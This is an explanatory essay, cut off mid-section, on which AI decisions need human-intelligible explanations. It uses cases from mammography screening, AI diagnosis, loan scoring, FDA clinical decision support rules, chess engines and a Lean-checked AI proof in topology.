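# Which kinds of AI decisions require a human-intelligible explanation

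## The question and three cases

In artificial intelligence, explainability means being able to say why a model produced a given output, in terms its audience can understand. People have wanted this for decades. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current models have no such rules. Developers train them on examples, which often produces a system that does well on tests but whose individual outputs nobody can explain. People accept some of those outputs because of the test results alone but expect reasons for others, and doctors, philosophers and lawyers disagree about what separates the two. Three cases help to clarify the disagreement.

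### A mammogram, a diagnosis and a loan

Screening programmes use mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, to look for early cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how radiologists in southwest Sweden worked with a commercial model called Transpara. The model gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each level. For scores of 8 and above, it also marks suspicious spots on the image. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, who looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which compared two releases of such software, found that the newer one gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected. But a woman the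 programme calls back may still want to know what on the image looked wrong. Her radiologist may want to know whether the model reacted to the faint cluster of calcium the radiologist can also see, or to something else.

In the diagnostic case, a language model reads a patient's notes and laboratory values and proposes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Models have become good at this. In a study published in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues tested one on 76 emergency department cases. At triage, it identified the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of them, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model had only the health records that the physicians had at the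 time.

Another *Science* study tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes one of those cases, a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. The language model GPT-5, working alone, pursued nerve disease through a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO, in which a single model plays five doctors, one of them assigned to argue with the rest, connected the bleeding gums with a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. That suggested scurvy, and a blood test for vitamin C confirmed it. A physician reading this output can ask which findings support scurvy, which count against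 nerve disease, and what test would decide between them.

The loan case comes from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which describes a lender that uses a model to estimate an applicant's chance of defaulting. The lender then adjusts the amount or the interest rate, or refuses the loan. A refused applicant is a decision subject, the person a decision is about, and may never see the model. She may want to know which facts counted against her, whether they are correct, and what she could change before applying again. A refusal is also hard to check, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. By contrast, a biopsy can supply the ground truth for a suspicious mammogram, meaning an independent answer against which to score the output, and a vitamin C test did the same for scurvy.

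### Why the models are opaque

Suppose each of these models is a neural network, as the mammogram model and the language model are. A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The mammogram enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum. A common rule turns negative sums into zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and after many layers the network outputs a risk score. A language model does this with numbers that stand for fragments of words, and it outputs the next fragment.

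A program, not a person, sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the known answer for an example, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, using biopsy results to label more than 10,000 cancers.

Nothing in this process is secret, at least to the developer. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that the calculation is hard to understand because it has too many operations for anyone to survey and because no single operation has a meaning a person could interpret. No one weight stands for "irregular edge" or "unpaid debt". Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that anyone with access to a network can print every weight and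 intermediate value, but that this printout, though a true record of how the output came about, is useless for any serious problem.

A model is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even when they can read its code and parameters. A lender that keeps a short scoring formula secret poses a different problem, which publishing the formula would solve.

One can also understand a model in general without understanding why it produced a particular output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) treats explaining the whole model and explaining one outcome as separate technical problems. A radiologist might know broadly what Transpara responds to without knowing why one examination scored a 10. A model's mistakes are hard to predict when people don't understand the model as a whole. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full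 moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave several reasons for using opaque models in a panel recounted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. More complex models are more accurate in some domains, especially with images and sound, where the relevant relations are hard to summarise. Large systems often combine many models, which makes results hard to trace even if each part is manageable. Opaque models are also often easier to train. But it isn't clear how much accuracy people would lose by insisting on simpler models. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

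### Three things that people call an explanation

Someone who asks why a mammogram scored 10 could get any of three replies, and people call all of them explanations.

One reply gives stated reasons, which are considerations that support the conclusion. For example, fine, irregular calcium deposits in a tight cluster can be a sign of early cancer, and this image has such a cluster. These can be good reasons whether or not they had any part in producing the score. Another reply is an account of the internals, which describes the computation, such as which pixels raised the score or which component of the network responded strongly. The third reply is evidence that the system is reliable. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that in the Swedish trial, radiologists with the model's support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

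The reasons that justify a decision can easily differ from the internal process that produced it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) draw on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act whether or not they are good reasons, and normative reasons, which justify the act. For example, a loan officer might turn down an applicant out of dislike, even though the applicant's debts justify the refusal.

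In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, describes a hospital model that predicted mortality. A visit from a priest was among the strongest signs it had found. The predictions were accurate and the visit did help drive them, but it doesn't explain why a patient is dying. Shah worries that clinicians who see such an account will abandon a useful model. One of the main disputes in the field is whether a person should be able to demand the reasons for an outcome, such as why a patient is dying, or an account of how the model reached its prediction.

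Evidence of reliability doesn't explain why a decision was made, but it can sometimes take the place of an explanation. Shah points out that doctors prescribe drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs help. In his mortality example, the useful response to a prediction is to call the family, and to do that a clinician needs to know only that nine of the model's last ten such predictions were right. Information about performance can also help a user justify overriding an output, for instance when a model has a poor record with similar patients. But because this information describes a group of cases, the refused applicant can't use it to find out whether the lender had her income right.

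Buijsman sorts the literature into two camps on whether the substitution is good enough. One holds that sufficient accuracy makes explanation unnecessary because better outcomes are what matter. The other holds that people are owed things that accuracy does not provide, such as being able to argue their own case.

### How people get explanations out of models

The most direct way is to use a model simple enough to read. Shah's example is a standard equation that calculates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack from nine facts, including age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history. The equation uses only multiplication and addition, so anyone can follow it. Because high cholesterol and high blood pressure contribute to heart attacks, describing how the equation works also gives reasons for the patient's risk and suggests a treatment. Babic and colleagues do not object to models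 like this where someone can build them. Such models are difficult to build for images and free text, where a simple model that performs as well as a complex one may not exist.

The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a second method or the model itself generates after the output. For images, this is usually a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Sheh and Monteath observe that this identifies what the model used but not how the model used it. For example, a bright patch over a lump doesn't show whether the lump's edge or its density mattered.

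LIME and SHAP, two methods that score input features, come up often. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to an opaque model's behaviour near one case and reports the weights as the explanation. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features by averaging what each one adds when the features enter the calculation in different orders.

The idea behind SHAP comes from game theory, and Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the car, the fare is 10 dollars, and Bob adds 10 when he joins. If Bob calls it, the fare is 15, and Alice adds 5. Alice's fair share is the average of 10 and 5, or 7.50 dollars, and Bob's is the average of 10 and 15, or 12.50. In a loan model, income and debt take the places of Alice and Bob.

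A refused applicant, whom Babic and colleagues call Steve, might learn from LIME that he would have got the loan if his income were some percentage higher. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights for the same model, because LIME approximates the model's curve with a straight line, which can stay close to the curve near one applicant but can't follow it everywhere.

Unlike the others, language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary prose. For the scurvy patient, this text might mention the bypass, the diet and the gums, and a physician could check each against the chart. But reading the text cannot establish whether it is a faithful explanation, one that correctly reports what produced the output. Sheh and Monteath point out that any single decision fits an unlimited number of explanations, only one of which matches the actual process, and that the person receiving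 an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is that one.

### Who is asking, and for what

Tomsett and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether a system is interpretable without also asking to whom. They distinguish six roles people can have in relation to a model, including that of people whose data was used to train it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), Dhar, Brandl and colleagues use four groups, which are enough for the cases here.

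| Who asks | Purpose | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| User acting on the output | To accept or override it | Does scurvy account for the weak legs as well as the gums? | Reasons in this case, and the model's record on similar ones |
| Decision subject | To understand, contest or change the outcome | Would the lender approve a smaller loan? | The deciding factors in plain words, and what would change the result |
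| Developer | To find and repair faults | Does the mammogram score depend on the make of the scanner? | A detailed account of the internals |
| Auditor | To check fairness, safety and compliance | Does the loan model refuse one group more often at equal risk? | Outcome statistics, documentation and sometimes the internals |

Real situations are less clear-cut than the table. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree on who makes the decision in the diagnostic case, because the doctor is responsible for the treatment but the patient makes the final choice. At the lender, the employee who talks to applicants may only be passing on a rule set by senior staff. People who want explanations can also have conflicting interests. An applicant who knows exactly how the score works can game it, which gives the lender a motive to tell her less.

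How accurate an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. If a service robot takes an odd route and its owner asks why, Sheh and Monteath think a plausible story is enough, and may even work better than the true explanation if it is easier to understand. An investigator looking into a self-driving car crash needs the actual cause, because a plausible story could lead someone to repair the wrong part.

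So whether AI must be explainable depends on the task, who wants the explanation and why. The task matters because finding a suspicious spot on an image differs from weighing a patient's history, though researchers disagree about how sharp that line is. The recipient and the purpose matter because neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc explanation automatically gives recipients what they need, according to *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods. Shah thinks "judicious testing should be enough" for a model that helps clinicians treat patients, but he wants the law to require a causal explanation when a system automatically denies people loans, bail or job interviews.

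## Recognition tasks and reasoning tasks

Many people think that an AI model should show its steps when it does a reasoning task but need not when it does a recognition task. In a recognition task, a person or model assigns a label to an image, sound or signal. Examples are reading a mammogram, telling a cat from a fox, and recognizing your sister's voice from a single "hello". People who do these tasks well usually can't state the rule they use, so on this view an opaque model doesn't have to give reasons either. In a reasoning task, a person or model reaches a conclusion from several pieces of evidence by steps that someone can state and dispute, as when a physician diagnoses scurvy from a gastric bypass, a diet with little fruit, and bleeding gums.

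### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosophical root of this view is a remark by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He later rephrased this as knowing more than we can tell. For example, a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or the wrong idea, and still ride well.

Faces are his best example. Any description you can give of a friend will fit millions of other people, yet you could pick her out from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time tried to solve this problem with a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness chose the closest matches and the police assembled a composite, which could serve only as one clue among others. Photographs sometimes fail too. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of Gold, his suspected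 accomplice, Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking about.

Polanyi explained this by what we attend to. Someone who recognises a face relies on the details of the eyes and mouth but attends to the person, and so cannot report the details. An experiment he cited shows that a person can discriminate reliably and still give a false account of how. Psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones.

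A recognition task may still follow a rule. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that people can observe the telltale details once somebody has pointed them out. Psychologists have since made a similar point about fast, automatic judgements. According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, these may well follow rules that long practice has made implicit. A task is a recognition task if the people who are good at it can't state the rule, even though a researcher might still find it.

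### Why nobody wrote a rule for cats

Programmers ran into the same problem when they tried to automate recognition. The philosopher Scott Robbins notes in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025) that one of the first interesting uses of machine learning was reading handwritten numbers, and that it was used because people could not describe the patterns well enough to turn them into code.

Suppose you try to write a rule for recognizing the digit 7. A 7 has a horizontal stroke at the top, which joins at its right end to a stroke slanting down to the left. But some people add a crossbar, some curve the top stroke, and some leave a gap at the corner. Others write a 1 with such a long flag that it satisfies the rule for a 7. Each exception needs another rule, and the new rules interfere with the old ones. The computer also has only a grid of brightness values to work with, so "stroke" needs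 its own rule, and sliding the digit three pixels to the right changes most of the numbers in the grid.

A rule for recognizing cats is harder to write. If it requires pointed ears, whiskers and a tail, it will accept a fox and reject a cat curled up with its face hidden.

People can say which pictures show cats even though they can't say how they know. Their labelled examples are enough to train a network, which learns a rule of sorts that nobody wrote and that may not use ears or whiskers.

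Robbins gives a toy lending rule that approves a loan if the applicant earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or earns more than 3,000 and has no debt, and otherwise rejects it. The rule is crude, but unlike the cat classifier, it has steps that anyone can trace and object to, for example by arguing that 5,000 is too high or that the rule ignores savings.

Robbins concludes from this that nobody can judge a verbal explanation of what an image model did, because it would be a translation of a pattern that people cannot articulate. Similarly, someone who knows no German has to take another person's word that a German sentence means "have a nice day". This conclusion seems too pessimistic. If an explanation attributes the answer "cat" to the whiskers, someone can paint them out and see whether the answer changes, though this tests only one claim about the pattern and doesn't recover the whole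 of it.

### How US law draws the line

American law on medical software contains a line that runs close to this one. The 21st Century Cures Act took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device. Devices come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may need its clearance or approval before anyone can sell them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January 2026, sets out how it reads the law. The guidance isn't binding, but developers have good reason to follow it. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

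1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
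4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria classify software by its inputs. Medical information is roughly what clinicians tell each other or a patient when they discuss care, such as a blood pressure of 120/80. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. A single laboratory glucose result is therefore medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device.

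The FDA admits that one sample and a stream lie on a continuum, and some of its examples look fairly arbitrary. Software can qualify for the exemption if it interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel or a lung patient's average daily step count, but not if it interprets five consecutive intervals between heartbeats or hourly oxygen readings, which the FDA considers patterns.

Radiology provides another pair of examples. Software is exempt if it takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then reviews and finalises. If the same software also analyses the image to generate the findings, it is a device. This fits the recognition idea, because in the exempt version a radiologist has already examined the image and described it in words that other clinicians can question. The FDA also counts a summary of an image-reading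 program's output ("twelve CAD annotations are present") as medical information, so long as that program is legally on the market. An exempt tool can therefore rely on an opaque model to do the recognising, provided that model has already gone through regulatory review.

Software can stay outside FDA device regulation if it offers a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, but not if it gives a definitive diagnosis from images or heart waveforms. The FDA also treats software as a device if it ranks possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image, even though that answer is less definite.

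Still, the match with recognition and reasoning is imperfect. A program that checks a glucose monitor for dangerously low readings is a device, even though it might only compare each number with a threshold, which is an easy rule to state. An enormous neural network that analyzes only ordinary medical records passes the first criterion, though nobody can follow what it does. Whether that network is regulated depends mostly on the fourth criterion.

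### What the clinician has to be able to review

The fourth criterion is the part of the law that concerns explanation, and what it requires depends heavily on the meaning of "the basis" of a recommendation. The FDA recommends that the developer identify the inputs and their relevance, and describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. That description covers the general approach, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the data represent her patients. The output should also include information relevant to the individual case, including any missing or corrupted data. Showing how the logic applied to the patient also helps, for instance by listing which of the patient's details matched which criteria in a practice guideline.

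The background information the FDA wants combines what the previous section called stated reasons and evidence of reliability. It doesn't include the model's weights, and it is the same however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

As an example of software that passes, the guidance describes a program that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines to the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics. The program shows the clinician which guidelines it used, how the patient fits their criteria, and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

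In another example, the software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report but not the image, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarise its performance using later cancer detection. The use isn't urgent, and the clinician has the training to assess the evidence. The FDA still counts the software as a device, even with a summary of good results, because the clinician can't tell which information it considered, can't see details such as the mix of breast density and ethnicity in the data, and isn't told the key variables behind the recommendation.

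It is less clear how a language model could meet the FDA's criteria. The law firm Covington pointed out that the previous version of the guidance, dated 6 January, did not address how AI products could do so. The current version mentions AI techniques only as one approach a developer might describe. A language model can easily produce a paragraph that looks like the kidney software's explanation, matching the patient's findings to a guideline. The guidance doesn't settle whether that paragraph must also faithfully explain how the model got its answer.

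Urgent uses fail the fourth criterion however good the explanation is. The FDA reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert went off. Time pressure makes this bias worse. So software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can qualify for the exemption, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. Software that uses a radiologist's report to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient is also a device, even though the report is ordinary medical information in plain words. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical".

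These urgent cases are hard to reconcile with reading the law as a rule about recognition and reasoning. Deciding on a transfer from a written report is a reasoning task whose steps a neurologist could state and dispute the next morning, but it loses the exemption because nobody can dispute them in time.

The law allows all of these tools to be opaque. A developer can either let clinicians check the recommendations for themselves or submit the tool to a regulator concerned with whether it is safe and effective. Developers of image software must take the second route. The fourth criterion also assumes a trained reader, and the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device even if it explains them well.

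### Doctors who diagnose at a glance

Polanyi's work gives little support to a sharp line between recognition tasks and reasoning tasks, because he grouped medical diagnosis with recognising faces. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, he wrote, but the list is useless until a student has learnt to apply it at the bedside, much as a taxonomist learns to classify insects through years of practice.

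Later research largely supports him. Most psychologists who study diagnosis use a dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic pattern recognition (Type 1) from slow, deliberate thinking that applies rules (Type 2). *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* presents a version in which Type 1 suggests a diagnosis and Type 2 verifies it. The evidence includes experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after seeing an image for a fifth of a second, too short a time to examine it piece by piece. In another experiment, doctors did better on a skin case if they had just seen a similar one.

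Most diagnostic reasoning in primary care is intuitive, according to *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, and experienced general practitioners often recognise a disease before they consciously analyse its features. The evidence that some clinicians test one hypothesis after another comes from complex cases. *Transforming clinical reasoning* similarly associates pattern recognition with familiar presentations and analysis with unfamiliar ones. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* points out that fast, intuitive reasoning can be highly accurate with very little information. Sánchez argues that gaps in knowledge contribute to failed diagnoses about as much as biases do, and so rejects the common view that doctors go wrong mainly by thinking too fast.

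A task counts as a reasoning task if someone can state and dispute the steps to the answer, even if the person performing it doesn't think through them. A doctor who has seen scurvy before might recognise it as the patient walks in, but her colleague can still ask about the diet, point out that something else could explain the weak legs, and order a vitamin C test. If the definition required the doctor to reason through the steps herself, it would exclude a lot of everyday diagnosis.

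But a radiologist can also make claims that a colleague can dispute. She can say that the calcium deposits are fine, irregular and tightly clustered. If her colleague doesn't see them as irregular, though, she can only tell him to look again. In the scurvy case, people can argue through several more steps before anyone has to point to the patient's gums. Every argument eventually depends on recognition, since somebody has to recognise the bleeding as bleeding. Polanyi thought that even the most explicit statement depends on a tacit act of understanding. So the two kinds of task differ only in degree, according to how much of the support for a conclusion people can put into words.

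### Models that look and reason at once

In ordinary medicine, the radiologist's report is useful because it separates recognition from reasoning. The radiologist writes down what the scan shows, and a second doctor combines those findings with the rest of the case. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, they can work out whether the mistake was in reading the scan or in reasoning from the findings.

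A model that takes images and text can diagnose a patient from a scan and notes without writing a report. The developer could have it write out its findings first, which would let the doctor compare them with the scan, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its diagnosis.

The FDA's rule here depends on whether the software analyses a medical image. Software that proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based on the diagnosis, the patient's age and other conditions can stay outside device regulation. If it also analyses a PET brain scan, it is regulated as a device, even if it mostly weighs written facts. This rule is workable for sorting products, but it doesn't help much in deciding which outputs need reasons, because the doctor still has to choose a treatment and may have just as many questions about how the software weighed the patient's other illnesses.

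### A surprising move

Chess poses a different problem. It is one of the clearest cases of reasoning, and strong players can explain their moves. Robbins gives the example of a move that threatens a fork, takes space in the centre and uncovers an attack on a rook. But when grandmasters comment on a live game, they consult a chess engine, and it often recommends a move that none of them understands. They ask what the idea behind it is, and they take the move seriously even though the engine gives no explanation.

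The same thing happened in public in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at the board game Go. The program's developers estimated that a human would play move 37 of the second game about one time in 10,000. People watching thought the move was strange, and some thought it was a mistake. As the game went on, it became clear that the move was brilliant.

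In some reasoning tasks, people accept an output without reasons because the system keeps being right, which is also why they might accept a label from an image model. Grandmasters would like an explanation of a chess engine's move so they can play better, but they don't need one to decide whether the move is good.

### Outputs that someone can verify

Because of cases like this, Robbins also divides AI outputs by whether anyone can verify them independently. If his daughter says she has cleaned her room, he can go and look, or he can trust her because she has told the truth many times before. If she says school was great, he has nothing to check, so he might ask her what made it great.

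People can check some AI outputs by other means. A person can look at a picture to see whether there's a cat in it, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous. Other outputs can be judged by their results in what Robbins calls a game scenario, where it is clear who has won and only the moves affect the result. Promotion at work is only loosely a game, because too many other things affect it.

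The outputs that nobody can verify include what he calls ideals, such as the best candidate for a job. Even if the person the algorithm picked turns out to be excellent, someone else in the pool might have been better. He also puts generative AI in this category, arguing that text can serve its purpose or fail to but cannot be correct as such, even if people can check its factual claims.

Robbins argues that explaining a verifiable output has no ethical value. An explanation is supposed to give the doctor control over the diagnosis, and she already has that control because she can order the biopsy. Hearing that the mole had a certain edge pattern is not very interesting compared with the result. He grants that such explanations can be useful for research, since an unexpected feature might lead to a discovery about skin cancer.

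Hiring is different because people disagree about the considerations themselves. Members of a committee may dispute whether they can learn anything about a candidate from citation counts, and no later event will settle who was right. Robbins thinks the same is true of refusing a loan. A lender's employee who doesn't know what went into the refusal has no basis for endorsing or rejecting it. Reasons matter in these decisions, but Robbins doubts that post hoc methods such as SHAP can supply them. He compares using one to asking an outside committee to guess why the hiring committee chose as it did, without speaking to any of its members. He advises avoiding opaque models wherever people need to interpret the result.

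This division has some problems. The mole example works well only when the model predicts cancer. If it predicts that the mole is benign, nobody cuts the mole out, and a mistake may stay hidden until the disease has spread. So although a biopsy could verify either answer, in practice it mainly checks predictions of cancer. Games are also less clear-cut than Robbins suggests, because a player can lose after an excellent move or win after a blunder. A long run of victories shows that the engine is strong, and people infer that the odd-looking move is probably good, but this is weaker than verifying the move itself.

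### A proof that nobody has to follow

Mathematics is a harder test because a proof consists entirely of reasoning, and for most of history mathematicians could only find out whether a proof was correct by following it. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the major open problems in topology, and a computer has checked the central result.

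According to the conjecture, any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as that sphere. The surface of an ordinary ball is two-dimensional, because a position on any small patch of it takes two coordinates. The four-dimensional sphere is the analogous surface in five-dimensional space. Two spaces have the same topology if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions, and they are smoothly the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates why the second condition is stricter with the function y = x³. Its inverse, the cube root, is continuous but has a vertical tangent at zero, and so has no finite derivative there.

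One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but showing that a space is a counterexample means ruling out every smooth map at once. Mathematicians do that with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. If the invariant differs between two spaces, no such map exists.

The release includes a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Lean's checker tests whether a proof establishes the stated theorem from the definitions and axioms. It accepted this one, which uses only the standard axioms and skips no steps. GeekRadar reports that the Lean proof doesn't follow the lead paper's argument. The lead paper uses an invariant from Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a count of objects called monopoles.

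The mathematician Kim Morrison, who had helped develop the programme behind the Khovanov argument, was thrilled to see it used (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). But the argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", Morrison joked, adding that this was how mathematics worked in late 2026. This reverses the traditional order, since the argument closest to Morrison's own research was the one still unchecked. Morrison invited readers to have their AIs work on it.

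Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, explains that people must still make sure the formal statement means what the theorem means. Its example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as a statement but will never accept a proof of it. Some statements take much more reading to check. To understand the formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem, a reader needs around 5,600 lines of definitions.

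Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Xena's author almost certainly did not read them when the company asked him to look at it. His computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

People have to understand the claim being proved, but they don't have to understand the argument or know what happened inside the model that found it. The proof counts against the view that reasoning always needs an explanation a person can follow. It also doesn't fit Robbins's division very well, because a generative model wrote it, yet it is plainly correct or incorrect.

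Lean checks the reasoning itself, whereas a biopsy checks only the conclusion. A Lean proof consists entirely of reasons, each supporting what comes after it, but there are too many for a person to follow, so a program checks them instead. This works because every step is a matter of logic. No program can certify in the same way that a patient with bleeding gums and a poor diet has scurvy, because those findings make the disease only probable and somebody could have recorded them wrongly.

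### Whether ease of checking is what matters

The two divisions sort many cases the same way, which makes it hard to tell which one determines whether a decision requires an explanation. The cases they sort differently are more useful for answering that question.

| | Someone can check the answer | Nobody can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition task | Is this mole cancerous? | Is this photograph beautiful? |
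| Reasoning task | Is this proof correct? Is this chess move good? | Who is the best candidate? |

The mole and the job candidate get the same answer on either view, but the cases in the other two boxes don't. People accept the proof and the chess move without following the reasoning, though both are reasoning tasks. Rating a photograph as beautiful is clearly a recognition task, but no track record could persuade someone who disagrees, because there is no independent answer to score the model against. Robbins uses beauty as his example of a classification that nobody can meaningfully verify. In both boxes, whether people will accept the output depends much more on whether they can check it than on the kind of task.

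This also suggests why the distinction between recognition and reasoning seemed right. Recognition tasks usually have many known answers. People can label large numbers of cat pictures, and hospitals have years of biopsy results, so developers can test an image model thoroughly before anybody relies on it. Reasoning tasks are more often one-off judgements with no answer key. The kind of task is therefore a decent guide to how easy it will be to check the answers, but not in mathematics, where reasoning can now be easy to check.

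But an easy check protects the current patient only if it comes in time, is affordable, and catches the errors that matter, including a mole that the model wrongly classifies as benign. For the stroke patient, the check comes too late: doctors may know within days whether the transfer was right, but they have to decide now. A check that fails any of these conditions can still add to a track record for later patients.

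When a decision can't be tested independently, examining the reasons for it may be the only way to check it. A hiring committee can't look up the right answer, but its members can notice that a candidate's supposed weakness is really a gap in employment for parental leave. The distinction between recognition and reasoning tasks matters here because it indicates whether there will be reasons worth examining. If a model is used to judge from people's faces whether they are untrustworthy, there is no independent test of its judgments and no reason to examine beyond the person's appearance, so the sensible response is not to use it.

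Checking also settles only whether to accept an output, and the grandmasters already believe the engine when they ask what the idea is.

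## Why recognition is often accepted on tested accuracy

People accept many recognition models on test results alone. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

1. People can score the model's outputs against ground truth.
2. The cases in the test resemble the cases the model will meet in use.
3. People can't say how they recognise things either, so demanding it of a machine gains nothing.

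If the scores are sound and the test cases are typical, the model should be right about as often in use as in the test. The remark about people is meant to answer anyone who still wants an explanation. The best evidence for this argument comes from breast screening, while chest X-rays present most of the difficulties.

### Hinton's handwritten 2

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, has argued that people cannot fully explain how they recognize things. In the late 2010s he was trying to persuade doctors to adopt these networks. According to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he wrote a 2 on a piece of paper and asked what made it a two. People will name some features if pushed, he said, but he could show them other 2s with none of those features. In his view, a radiologist reading a scan is in the same position,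 so an opaque model is no worse.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes a stronger view, that regulators should judge neural networks purely on performance and behaviour because people's own explanations are stories they make up afterwards for an audience. The paper compares this to criminal law, which punishes acts and not thoughts, but adds that few people share the view.

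In May 2024 Hinton gave a different argument, which doesn't depend on people. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he imagines a network answering a yes-or-no question using data with 600,000 weak regularities that point to yes and 300,000 equally weak ones that point to no. The answer is clearly yes, but the only way to explain it is to go through the 600,000. He sees no reason to expect a simple explanation when the evidence is like this. In the same interview he admitted he had been wrong to predict in 2016 that AI would be much better than clinicians at reading medical images by 2021.

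Neither argument fully establishes the conclusion. Even if radiologists can't state their rule and often misreport it when they try, knowing a model's rule could still be useful. Developers can study a network in ways that nobody can study a radiologist, such as running it on a thousand altered copies of one scan or recording every intermediate value. The later argument assumes that the evidence is spread across many weak cues. If a single strong cue drives many of a model's answers, a short explanation exists, and doctors would want to hear it. Some chest X-ray models seem to rely on such cues.

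### What the Swedish trial tested

The best evidence for relying on accuracy comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination.

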